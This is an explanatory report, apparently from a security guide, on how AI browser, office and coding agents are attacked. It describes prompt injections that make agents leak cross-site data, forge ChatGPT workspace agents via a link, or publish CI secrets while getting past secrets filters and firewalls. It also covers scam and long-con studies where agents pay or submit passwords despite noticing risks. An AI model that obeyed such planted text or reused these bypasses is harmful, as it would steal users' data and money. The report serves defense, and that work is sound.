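Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant. They reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later, which Brave found incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published the details on August 20. In a later update, Brave said it had reported the problem again after further testing showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

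Before launching Comet, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser's AI features. Trail of Bits showed that four prompt injection techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026). Perplexity has published its response to the findings. Because Perplexity's own auditors found similar problems, it is hard to dismiss Brave's report as an attack on a competitor. Brave disclosed more weaknesses in October 2025. PPC Land described one in which Comet's text recognition could read instructions in a screenshot that were too faint for a person to notice.

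#### The rule that agents get around

Ordinary browsers have long protected people who open a dangerous page while logged in to their bank. The protection is the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 and stops one website from reading another's data. A page's origin consists of three parts of its address:

o(w) = (scheme, host, port)

A page's origin consists of a scheme (usually http or https), a host (the name of the site) and a port (a number that identifies a service on the site's server). When a script (a small program inside a web page) tries to read data from another page, the browser compares the two origins and allows access only if all three parts match. A script on a stranger's site therefore can't read a bank statement open in the next tab. Even the http and https versions of the same page have different origins.

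The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. A user can copy an account number from the bank's page and paste it into any form, because browsers are designed on the assumption that users intend such actions. A browser agent can also read one site and type into another, and the browser treats what it types as the user's own action. An attacker who gets an agent to follow written instructions can therefore use it to move data that the policy prevents scripts from reading.

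For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Franziska Roesner and David Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers or browser extensions in January and February 2026: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Comet. They built harmless test websites about a fictional person named Alice and her favorite animals, then asked each agent questions to find out which parts of which pages it could see.

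In four of the seven products, the agent could read a frame (a page shown inside another page, as many advertisements are) from a different origin. These were Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The other three did not appear to give their agents the contents of any frame. Firefox was the most restrictive, giving its agent only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarize it.

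The products that were strict about frames had other weaknesses. Copilot in Edge ignored frames, but it was the only product that could read several open tabs from different sites without asking for permission. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the user had typed into a login form, although the screen showed only dots. Claude for Chrome, an extension with permission to work on every site, could also run its own scripts inside other sites' pages. The researchers considered this the most dangerous ability they found.

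Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out a complete data theft on Atlas in two versions. In the first, a page stole the contents of a frame it had embedded from another site. In the second, the frame stole the contents of the page around it. The second is more worrying on today's web because many sites display third-party advertisements, whereas many sensitive sites don't allow other sites to embed them. A malicious advertisement beside an inbox could steal the text of the emails.

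The study found only that the necessary conditions existed in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. When the researchers asked the agents to do whatever a page instructed, these three refused and Atlas complied. The researchers had not tried to write convincing injections, so refusing this simple one is weak evidence of safety. This limitation also supports OpenAI's reason for declining the report, which was that it did not include a full prompt injection attack. The experiment on Atlas shows that data can cross between sites once the agent follows a page's instructions, but it does not measure how often a hostile page could make the agent follow them.

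The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined the findings, that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded, and that Google, Microsoft and Brave had engaged with them. The university announced no fix and said there was no clear way to solve the problem without giving up some of the browsers' abilities. Microsoft, whose browser was among those tested, funded part of the research through gifts. The paper recommends that people avoid these browsers for now, while the researchers' FAQ only advises caution, with a particular warning about Claude for Chrome.

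#### How often data crosses

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) tested five agents, including Comet and Atlas, on imitation websites. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task on a page with private information, such as a bank account or an insurance record. The user then sent the agent to a second site, where an attacker had planted instructions to reveal what it had just seen. The agent's record of its earlier steps still contained the private data, so the two pages did not need to be open at the same time.

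Wang and colleagues counted a run as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the targeted information into the second site. They combined ten kinds of private page with five kinds of public site and ran each combination three times on the commercial browsers. Their results for Atlas, which used GPT-5.5, add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs (66 percent). Comet leaked in 92 of 150 runs (61 percent) when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. These runs used handwritten injections. On the open-source agents, which the researchers could test automatically, injections that another model had refined through repeated attempts generally worked better.

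Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the second site imitated Google Forms, and in 12 of 30 when it imitated GitHub. The attacker controlled the whole page on the form but could only post a comment or an issue on GitHub, which may explain the difference. But a request for private details also looks more natural on a form, which exists to collect information, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

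The agents leaked nothing when they visited the two sites one after the other and nobody had planted instructions. But Wang and colleagues found one case in which an agent leaked private information without an attacker. They embedded a private page inside a public one and asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser agent, to summarize everything on the page and enter the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied private information into the public site every time. It arguably did as it was told, since the user had asked for everything, but an employee could easily make the same request without noticing what the embedded page contained.

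These rates come from tests that used invented private data and pages built to cause leaks, so they don't measure how often an employee's browser agent would encounter such a page. But they show that the refusals in the Washington study gave limited reassurance about Comet, at least with the models tested in June.

In January 2026, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* recommended extending the same-origin policy to agents. Wang and colleagues built a version of this for BrowserOS. Their software labels each piece of data with the site it came from, keeps the label when the agent rewrites the data, and asks the user before the agent enters it on a different site. In their tests, leaks fell to zero and tasks took about 2 to 6 percent longer. The protection still depends on the user reading the question before approving it, and the result doesn't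 cover the commercial products.

Agents can also mix up information from different sites without leaking any. When the Washington researchers asked Comet near the end of their tests which animals Alice liked, it combined information from pages and conversations across the whole study. If one of those pages had been false, its contents might also have appeared in the answer. The researchers give the example of a fake bank website with a false telephone number. An agent might recognize the site as fraudulent when it visits, but later recall the number without its source. A user who then asks for the bank's number could call the fraudster.

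OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, from Sahib's personal website. But new attacks have continued to appear. In August 2026 Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, demonstrated one at the Black Hat security conference against Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Callahan reported for the news site Forkast that the agent only had to visit a page with hidden instructions, and that some of the vendors declined to release a patch. Copilot's inclusion suggests that companies should not rely on the Washington study's product ranking, because vendors change what their agents can do every few months.

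### A forged agent with an employee's access

Zenity Labs had reported a different attack on logged-in users a few weeks earlier, in July 2026, this one involving ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. Companies can connect these agents to services such as Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive and Teams, and run them on a schedule. An employee creates an agent by describing it in ordinary language to a tool called the agent builder. The employee normally chooses which services to connect, decides which actions need approval, tests the agent, and then publishes it.

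Zenity Labs found that a link to ChatGPT's agent builder could contain instructions, which the builder carried out as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could therefore send an employee a link to the real ChatGPT website, and if the employee clicked it, the builder would start creating an agent that the attacker had designed. In the demonstration, the builder connected the new agent to the employee's email and other services, turned off approval requests for Outlook, published the agent and scheduled it to run every few minutes. The attacker could then direct the agent by sending it emails.

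Like the agents in the browser cases, the forged agent used accounts that the employee had already connected. It did not steal a password or go through a new login, so multi-factor authentication could not stop it. Comet's agent acted during one request, while a forged agent would keep working for the attacker after the employee had closed the page. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), a forged agent could search for sensitive files, collect credentials, impersonate the employee and send colleagues links that created more forged agents.

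The attack required an employee who had logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service. A company using the product as intended would have had many such employees.

Two design decisions made the attack possible. The builder treated text in a link as if the user had typed and submitted it. This allowed a new version of cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a link or page makes someone's browser send a request they didn't intend. The builder also let the same text change security settings, so the instructions in a link could turn off the human approval that was supposed to check them.

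Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 4, 2026. By June 8, more than six weeks before Zenity published its findings, OpenAI had closed this route by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* also reported the fix. Zenity does not describe any change to the second weakness, which is that the builder can turn off approvals when the text it receives contains instructions to do so. Zenity's reports cover its own demonstrations and identify no real victims.

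### Agents that leak the keys they hold

Agents that work without a logged-in user need credentials of their own. A coding agent that runs automatically on a software project typically has a key that pays for its use of a language model, and often a token that lets it read or change the project. The model doesn't need access to either, because a separate program can use them on its behalf, as in the invoice example. But many coding agents can run arbitrary commands on the machine that stores these credentials, including commands that read them.

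The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent were vulnerable to prompt injection (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). All three can run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a software project, such as a new bug report or a proposed change to the code. The agents read the titles, descriptions and comments that people write in the project.

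The researchers placed instructions in that text. Anthropic's agent, which reviewed proposed changes for security problems, ran commands, found credentials and published them as one of its security findings or in the job's log. Google's agent revealed a complete key after reading a bug report and its comments. In the attack on Copilot, the researchers hid the instructions in a part of the text that GitHub does not display, and got past three further protections, including a secrets filter and a firewall that limits network connections.

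The firewall failed because the agents sent the stolen credentials out through GitHub, which they needed to contact to do their work. A company that blocks every unfamiliar address will still miss a secret posted in an ordinary comment on its own project.

Some projects were more exposed than others. GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, according to OODAloop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. This makes the attack on Anthropic's agent harder for a stranger, unless the project has loosened its settings. The default does not cover jobs that start when somebody comments on a bug report, which anyone can usually do on a public project. The attack on Copilot also needed a person to assign the attacker's bug report to the agent, though that is a normal thing to do.

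All three companies confirmed the findings, but none fully removed the cause. Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid the researchers $100, and blocked one of the tools that the attack used. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with different text, but had not tried to bypass the block. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions, but did not change the agent's tools. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of its design.

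Guan argues that the main fault is combining strangers' text, powerful tools and secrets in one environment. The repairs support this view, because they make a particular attack harder but leave all three together. An agent that reviews code for security problems has to read the code and report what it finds. It does not need to run arbitrary commands, and Guan thinks Anthropic should have given it only the tools that a review requires.

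The researchers tested their own attacks and did not report any thefts by criminals. At least one real attacker has reportedly used a similar method. The theft of Cline's publishing token began with an agent that read strangers' bug reports.

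## How agents fall for scams

The agents that published their own keys were following instructions that someone had planted in text they read, but a scam can work without planted instructions. Suppose an employee asks a browser agent to order a vacuum cleaner, and the agent ends up on a fake shop's website. The page has a price, a basket and a payment button, like a real shop's, and the agent pays because its user asked it to buy something.

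As with the supplier's false claim about its bank, a filter that looks for commands may find nothing, because each request (choose a model, enter an address, pay) is a normal part of the task. The facts that make the page fraudulent, such as who owns the web address or whether the goods exist, may not appear on it. A reliable check therefore needs information from elsewhere, such as the company's own list of approved suppliers.

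### Fake shops and other fraudulent websites

Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested some old scams on Perplexity's browser Comet in 2025. For Guardio's *Scamlexity*, Nati Tal and Shaked Chen used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart store, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet found the watch, filled in the user's saved address and card details, and completed the purchase without asking for confirmation. In others it refused, or left the checkout to the user.

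In the second test, Tal and Chen sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. It linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, and helped the user fill in the fake login form. The user never saw the sender's address, which was the clearest sign of fraud. Knowing how to check a sender doesn't help an employee if the agent presents only a to-do item.

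The third test used a fake CAPTCHA, a box that asks visitors to prove they are human. Comet clicked it and downloaded a file, which was harmless in the demonstration. But this page contained hidden text addressed to the agent, so the test was partly a prompt injection.

Guardio doesn't say how many times it ran each test or how often Comet failed. The tests show that these failures could happen in a product people were using, but they give little evidence of how common the failures were.

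Tal and Chen opened the fake shop's page for the agent. Earlier in 2025, researchers at Columbia University had reported that agents could reach a harmful page by themselves, because they trusted links in posts on popular sites such as Reddit. Search advertising is another route. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop using the supermarket chain ALDI's name that people could reach through a sponsored listing at the top of Google's results.

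In March 2026 Guardio published a second experiment on Comet, using a fake pet shop that asked the user to log in and claim a refund. According to Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, Comet identified the first three versions of the page as suspicious but accepted the fourth and submitted the user's login details, less than four minutes after the test began. Guardio had automated the changes between versions. This was a single reported run, again by a company with a product to sell, but it illustrates how agents differ from people as targets. A fraudster can practise in private on the same agent that the victims use, and a page that fools one copy will probably fool many others.

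Wu and colleagues provide better evidence on how often agents fall for ordinary web fraud. They collected reports of scam websites and rebuilt 363 of the sites on their own computers. The sites covered 26 languages and frauds ranging from fake investment platforms to rental deposit scams. Agents running on six models had one attempt at an ordinary task on each site, such as booking a rental. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it took the final harmful step, such as paying or submitting a password, regardless of what it said about the site.

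The share of attempts that deceived the agent ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It was 18 percent for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 Flash, and 26 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents completed at least 94 percent of comparable tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't just refusing most tasks.

Agents went ahead in 28 percent of the scams where the site asked for a payment, but in only 2 percent of those where it asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. This is probably because warnings about phishing are common in the text that models learn from, while making a payment is what the user of a shopping agent wants it to do. An agent's caution with passwords is therefore poor evidence that it will be careful with invoices.

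In 220 of the 492 attempts where the agent was deceived (45 percent), it mentioned a specific risk on the site before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which according to the site would not count toward the rent, and then paid it. Agents that raised a concern and continued usually cited the user's request, in effect treating permission to book a rental as consent to any terms the site added.

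When the researchers instead asked the agents directly whether each site was a scam, the agents identified 97 percent of the scam sites, including 95 percent of those that had deceived them. This suggests that much of the problem lies in when agents check for fraud. It doesn't prove that they had recognized the fraud the first time, because the question itself may have made them suspicious. After seeing the warning sign, only 13 of the 492 deceived agents opened a page with the site's terms, reviews or contact details.

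Wu and colleagues gave three models a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams. The warning lowered the rate at which the models were deceived by 24 percentage points, but it also lowered their task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference, so believing the money was fake was apparently not why they fell for scams.

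The rates at a real company could be higher or lower. The researchers made sure every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, and had to add that sign to about half of them. Many fake shops outside the test show no such sign, and buyers learn of the fraud only when nothing arrives. On the other hand, several of the models were small and inexpensive, and the agents started on the scam site instead of choosing it from search results. The researchers did not give the same tasks to people, so the results don't show whether agents fall for these scams more often than people do.

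### Scams in the mailbox

Office agents encounter many scams in email, mixed in with genuine messages that they have to act on. 1Password, which makes a password manager, built the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM) to test how models handle this. The benchmark has 30 workplace scenarios in which a model can use simulated email, a browser, forms and stored passwords. The user makes ordinary requests, and the model encounters the danger while carrying them out, for example a contractor's address that differs from the real one by one character. Only a few scenarios use prompt injection.

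Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, reports safety scores for eight models, averaged over three runs. The scores include partial credit, so they are not attack success rates. A model that warns its user and then complies scores higher than one that notices nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, at 35 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 highest, at 92 percent. Every model made at least one critical error in every run, such as giving away a password.

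Even Opus 4.6 fell for a scam when a user asked it to open a shared document and the link led to a fake Microsoft login page. The model fetched the user's password and submitted it, and only then pointed out that the address was a lookalike and explained how the trick worked. A separate program that compared the page's address with the one saved beside the password would have blocked the submission, regardless of when the model recognized the scam.

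In one scenario with no scammer, a user asked the agent to forward a coworker some meeting notes that contained database passwords. All eight models forwarded the notes in every run without comment. Better fraud detection would not have helped, because neither the request nor the recipient was suspicious.

1Password then gave the models a short guide to general security habits, about 1,200 words long, and their scores rose sharply, to between 95 and 99 percent. But 1Password produced both the guide and the test, and some of the guide's advice closely fits the test scenarios, although it mentions none of them. The benchmark also leaves out scammers who adapt to the agent.

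In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) first gave six email agents a sample of phishing messages from public collections, many of them decades old. All six agents handled every message safely. The researchers then generated new emails and adjusted them to each agent's reactions. Claude Sonnet 5 still handled every email safely, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did almost as well. Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K2.5 often missed the fraud and often did what the email asked. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed the fraud in many emails but complied less often.

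Tan and colleagues also tested nine other agents, using emails based on what had worked against the first six. Four of the nine detected fewer than 10 percent of these emails and complied with more than 45 percent. A company that tested one of those four on a standard collection of phishing emails might well have concluded that the agent was safe.

The emails that agents missed tended to present the request as part of work already under way. Agents more easily detected emails that used pressure and urgency, which staff training teaches people to look for. In a follow-up test, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 caught every email that relied on authority and urgency. The correlations in the main experiment were weak, though, and the batches of emails were small.

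The study counted a phishing email as "detected" if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or tried to unsubscribe, so an agent that archived a message without suspecting anything got credit. "Compliance" included clicking a link or drafting an unsafe reply. The agents only chose actions, and no program carried them out.

### A site that helps before it harms

Most scams in these tests had one chance to convince the agent. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu and colleagues instead used a fraudulent website that gave the agent correct help five times before a page asked for something harmful.

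Each of the 56 simulated company environments paired one of eight kinds of work, such as purchasing, software development or personnel records, with one of seven kinds of harm the agent might do: giving someone excessive permissions, leaking data, running untrusted code, changing an important record such as a supplier's bank account, switching off a protection, signing or sending something in the company's name, or permanently deleting files. The agent's instructions were neutral and never mentioned the site. In every environment the agent could finish the task without the harmful action, though sometimes more slowly.

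The scoring did not use the agent's own account of what it had done. Downloading untrusted code counted as a harm only if the agent also loaded and ran the file. None of the agents caused any of the harms when the site gave only honest help, so the scoring is unlikely to have counted normal work as an attack.

Codex with GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in 48 of the 56 environments (85.7 percent). ZCode, a coding agent from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so in 38 (67.9 percent) with GLM-5.3-Flash, and Qwen Code did so in 34 (60.7 percent) with Qwen3.7-Plus. The 71.4 percent average comes from these three rates. They are based on two tries, so the rate for a single try would be lower.

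Xu and colleagues ran four existing prompt injection attacks in the same environments, aimed at the same harmful actions. The injections succeeded in 19.6 to 32.1 percent of environments on average. This comparison favors the new attack because the injections had no earlier help. A second experiment, on two of the agents, gave the two strongest injections the same amount of help as the new attack. The table shows the share of the 56 environments in which each attack succeeded.

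| Attack | Codex, no help first | Codex, five helps first | ZCode, no help first | ZCode, five helps first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long con | 25.0% | 85.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% |
| Injection fitted to the page | 23.2% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| Injection refined by repeated trials | 14.3% | 32.1% | 25.0% | 51.8% |

The earlier help made all three attacks more effective on both agents. Without it, the long con worked on Codex barely more often than the injection tailored to the page. On ZCode, help more than doubled the success rate of the ordinary injections, so a large part of the danger comes from the help itself, whatever request follows.

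Help alone was not enough. The final page combined five persuasive elements, and removing any one of them cut the success rate on Codex from 85.7 percent to 29 percent or less. ZCode was less sensitive, with rates between 41 and 54 percent after a removal. An attack that depends so much on its exact presentation may work less reliably in practice than in the tests, although an attacker could keep trying.

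Xu and colleagues describe the agents' behavior as trust-like but do not claim that agents feel trust. After five successful steps, an agent may instead carry on simply because that is the most likely continuation of the text. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by having one site give the help and a different site make the harmful request, but they did not test this. Either way, a company should not let a site's past usefulness count as approval for a new kind of action.

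A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) had one agent ask another for something its user had not authorized, such as publishing a document it was only supposed to help prepare. The second agent had already agreed to the limited task. When the first agent cited that agreement as a reason to do more, the rate at which the second requested unauthorized actions rose from 43.3 to 96.7 percent. The earlier agreement was the same in both conditions, so the increase came from citing it. Boots tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional tasks, and counted attempted actions, which a separate permission check could still have blocked.

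How often the long con worked also depended on the kind of harm attempted. All three agents signed or sent something in the company's name in all eight environments that tested this (24 of 24 cases). Attempts to obtain excessive permissions worked in 13 of 24 cases, and attempts to switch off a protection worked in 14. As with payments and passwords in ScamWorld, the agents were more cautious about actions that sound like security problems than about ones that look like office work, although a false letter to a business partner can also be expensive.

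#### What a simulated web can show

The main experiment used a local search engine, so it did not test whether agents would find the fraudulent site among the millions on the public web. Xu and colleagues then published the help pages for all 56 tasks online, without the harmful requests, and had ZCode search with Bing. The agent found their page in 46 tasks and followed its guidance in 43 (76.8 percent of all tasks). In the other three, it declined to use the page because the task concerned the company's internal operations. It missed the page in ten tasks because similar public pages ranked higher.

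The paper concludes that the attack remains effective on the public web, but its test shows only that a new site can reach an agent and get it to cooperate. The researchers did not test the harmful step there, and they used only one agent. They again knew the tasks in advance, and a real attacker would also have to keep the site online without anyone reporting it.

Xu and colleagues also tested a defense called action-authorization separation, in which outside content can't authorize a sensitive action. No attack succeeded against the two agents that used it.

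### Sellers, suppliers and other agents

Some sellers will lie to an agent that buys things for a company. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examined this in a simulated market where some agents bought restaurant meals and contractors' services for customers and others represented the businesses. Some businesses could add false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections to their descriptions.

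Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, though a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. The older GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and injections often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. The two small models also made extra payments in response to ordinary lies, such as false credentials and reviews.

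All the models also had a weakness unrelated to lying. They chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and almost never the third. An agent that doesn't compare offers loses one of the simplest ways to notice that something is wrong with one of them.

Running a shop exposes an agent to dishonest or just persistent people for much longer. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Employees talked it into discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money. Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, whose second edition covers a full year and includes adversarial suppliers.

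*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) measured supplier fraud in more detail. Each of 18 models ran online stores through five simulated years, starting each year with 100,000 yuan. Of the 576 suppliers, 152 were fraudulent. Some inflated prices before a deal, and others delivered defective goods or short quantities afterwards. The benchmark comes from Alibaba, whose own Qwen models were among those tested.

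Every model lost money to fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 spent the smallest share of its purchasing budget on fraudulent suppliers, about 0.1 percent, while Qwen3.5-Plus spent about 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol made by far the most money, ending with an average of 1.43 million yuan, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. A company that judged this agent by its profits would have had no reason to suspect this weakness.

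The models approached fraudulent suppliers about equally often, but Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4 percent of these approaches and GPT-5.6 Sol after about 32 percent. Many agents also went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of the 1,141 deals with fraudulent suppliers, 943 involved an item that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice. Agents received no message identifying which supplier had sent a bad batch, so they had to work this out from their own records, and most models rarely used the notes they could keep.

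The ranking of individual models is uncertain because a few large orders made up much of the fraudulent spending and the results varied widely between simulated years. The repeat purchases are a firmer finding, and they suggest that somebody should inspect a new supplier's first delivery before the agent can order again. A spending cap would limit the loss in the meantime.

### Newer models and people

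Newer models are usually better at avoiding scams that resemble known ones. In 1Password's benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash scored 76 percent, compared with 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5.2 scored 81 percent, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4.1. The gap between GPT-4o and later models was similar in Microsoft's market.

The long con is an exception. When Xu and colleagues repeated it on ZCode with an older model, GLM-5.1, it succeeded in 25.0 percent of environments, compared with 67.9 percent for the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. The older model checked more things for itself and rejected suspicious steps more often, while the newer one went ahead with the task. The comparison covers only two models from one company, and they differ in more than age, since "Flash" usually denotes a faster, cheaper version. Still, the result is a good reason for companies to repeat their own tests after every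 change of model, including upgrades.

It is still unclear whether agents are easier to fool than people, because almost no studies have tested both on the same scam. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports that about 9 to 20 percent of people fall for simulated phishing, while email agents can fail more than 97 percent of the time. The agent figure comes from agents whose standing instructions the researcher had deliberately made as harmful as possible, and the human figures come from other studies that used different emails. The gap is therefore better evidence that bad instructions can make agents vulnerable than that agents in general are easier to fool.

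Two studies gave people and agents the same tasks, but they tested dark patterns rather than scams. Dark patterns are manipulative designs on otherwise ordinary websites, such as a paid extra that is already selected. In *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), the designs worked on the 200 human participants 31 to 33 percent of the time and on agents more than 70 percent of the time. Larger models and models that reasoned more were more susceptible. But in *SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), 29 people and five agents avoided the designs about equally well.

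## Deciding what an agent may reach

Every model in Gray Swan's competition failed some of the time, and a company can't fix a model's judgment. It is therefore safer to assume that an outsider will eventually control the agent, and to limit what that outsider could do by restricting the agent's access. This applies whether or not agents are easier to fool than people.

### An inventory of access

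The defender first lists everything the agent reads and who can write to each source. Anyone with an email account can send messages to a supplier mailbox. Staff maintain the purchasing records, but some of the text in them may have come from a supplier's invoice. The list should also include the makers of the agent's tools, because the attacker in the Australian-led guidance's procurement scenario got in through a minor tool.

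The defender next lists the agent's credentials and everything each one permits, including permissions the agent doesn't use. The defender then lists the actions the agent can take and works out the worst result a stranger could cause with each combination. Because the model receives all its material as one text, anyone who can write to one source the agent reads may be able to influence every action in that session.

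A hypothetical company with 2,000 suppliers uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads supplier email, looks up suppliers in the company's records and can change their bank details. It can't make payments, but a separate program pays approved invoices every week to whatever account is on file.

| What the agent can do | Worst result if a stranger directs it |
|---|---|
| Read email | A clerk receives a false summary |
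| Read email and look up vendors | The false summary quotes genuine records, which makes it more convincing |
| Read email and change bank details | The next payments to a supplier go to a criminal's account |
| All three | The same, and the agent can pick out the suppliers that the company owes most |

The permission to change bank details creates the fraud risk. Removing the vendor lookup would not prevent the fraud, because a criminal could still name a supplier and give a new account number in the email. Removing access to the mailbox would prevent it, but the agent would then have no work to do. If the company removes only the permission to change bank details, the worst that can still happen is that a clerk is misled.

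It is less convenient to have a clerk, rather than the agent, change suppliers' bank details. Suppose a company has 2,000 suppliers, one in 20 changes banks each year, and a clerk needs 15 minutes to phone the supplier and enter the new account. The 100 changes would take 25 hours a year, and some suppliers would wait a few days longer for the update. But if the company pays one of its larger suppliers $40,000 a month, a single diverted payment would cost far more than the clerk's time. The agent can still find the requests in the mailbox and prepare a draft for the clerk.

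To stop an agent from changing vendors' bank details, the company should remove its permission to do so, because a manipulated model may ignore an instruction not to. The purchasing system may also have a single permission that covers the whole vendor record, including the phone number. The company should remove that permission too, since an agent that can edit the phone number can redirect the clerk's verification call to a criminal.

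A company can also restrict who may use the agent. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes policies for this on its agent platform, AgentCore. In its example, two client companies share a customer service agent. One may call it from its own AWS account, and the other only through a private network. Such a policy limits who can address the agent directly, but it doesn't stop strangers from reaching the agent through emails it reads.

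The company then repeats the exercise with the remaining permissions until it could accept the worst result. Which results are acceptable is a business decision. Almost any company may accept a false summary that a clerk can correct, but a deleted customer database may be acceptable only to a company that has tested its backups.

### Rules that forbid combinations

A full inventory takes time, so security specialists have proposed shortcuts that rule out certain combinations of capabilities. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, called one such combination the "lethal trifecta". *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists its elements as exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to collect a secret and send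 it to them. Removing any one of the three elements prevents this theft.

The invoice agent does not have the full trifecta, because it can't send anything outside the company. But it can still redirect a payment. The trifecta describes the conditions for stealing data, and this fraud doesn't require any data to leave.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, covers more kinds of harm. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

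- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised. A person, or some other reliable check, has to approve what it does. The invoice agent has all three, so it would have needed this approval under Meta's rule.

The rule becomes too loose when a company applies it mechanically. Willison objected that it permits an agent with only properties A and C, which can still do harm. Suppose the company removes the vendor lookup and concludes that the agent can no longer access private data. The agent can still read an email and overwrite an account number. On a careful reading, property B still applies because the vendor file is a sensitive system, but a hurried reviewer could easily miss this.

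Counting the properties per session can also miss attacks that carry over from one session to the next. In about half of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues examined, the attacker's instructions could survive in the agent's memory or in stored content that it would read again. For example, a session that only browses the web might save an attacker's sentence that a later session, with access to payments, treats as the agent's own note. Companies should count memory as untrusted input if the agent could write to it after reading text from strangers.

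For other agents, both rules are too strict, because they treat access to private data as a yes-or-no matter when the damage depends on whose data the agent can see and how much. An agent that answers questions about deliveries has to read customers' emails, look up their orders and reply, so it has all the forbidden properties. But the program around it can restrict each lookup to orders placed from the sender's address, and send replies only to the address on file (the kind of check that failed at Instagram). The worst result is then a wrong answer to a customer about their own parcel.

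External communication is hard to remove completely. The coding agents that leaked their keys sent them out through GitHub, which they needed for their work. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that data could leave a sandbox on AgentCore through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. A company that relies on blocking external communication should test whether the block works.

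The rules are best used to quickly identify the agents that need a full inventory. An agent that passes may still need one if it can move money or delete records.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can act under its user's identity or its own. Browser agents usually use the user's. An advantage of this is that the agent can't open anything the user couldn't, which suits an assistant that serves many employees with different levels of access.

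Employees rarely need all of their access for one task, but an agent that uses an employee's account may have all of it. When a finance director asks for a summary of a web page, the agent may be able to approve payments while it reads text written by a stranger. The logs will also record the agent's actions as the director's, which makes a later investigation harder.

If an agent has its own identity, a company can give it less access than any employee has, switch it off without locking anybody out, and tell its actions apart from those of staff. The invoice agent needs its own identity in any case, because an incoming email starts it and there is no user whose identity it could borrow. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* describes a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft prescribes one identifier for each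 agent and permissions limited to what that agent may do.

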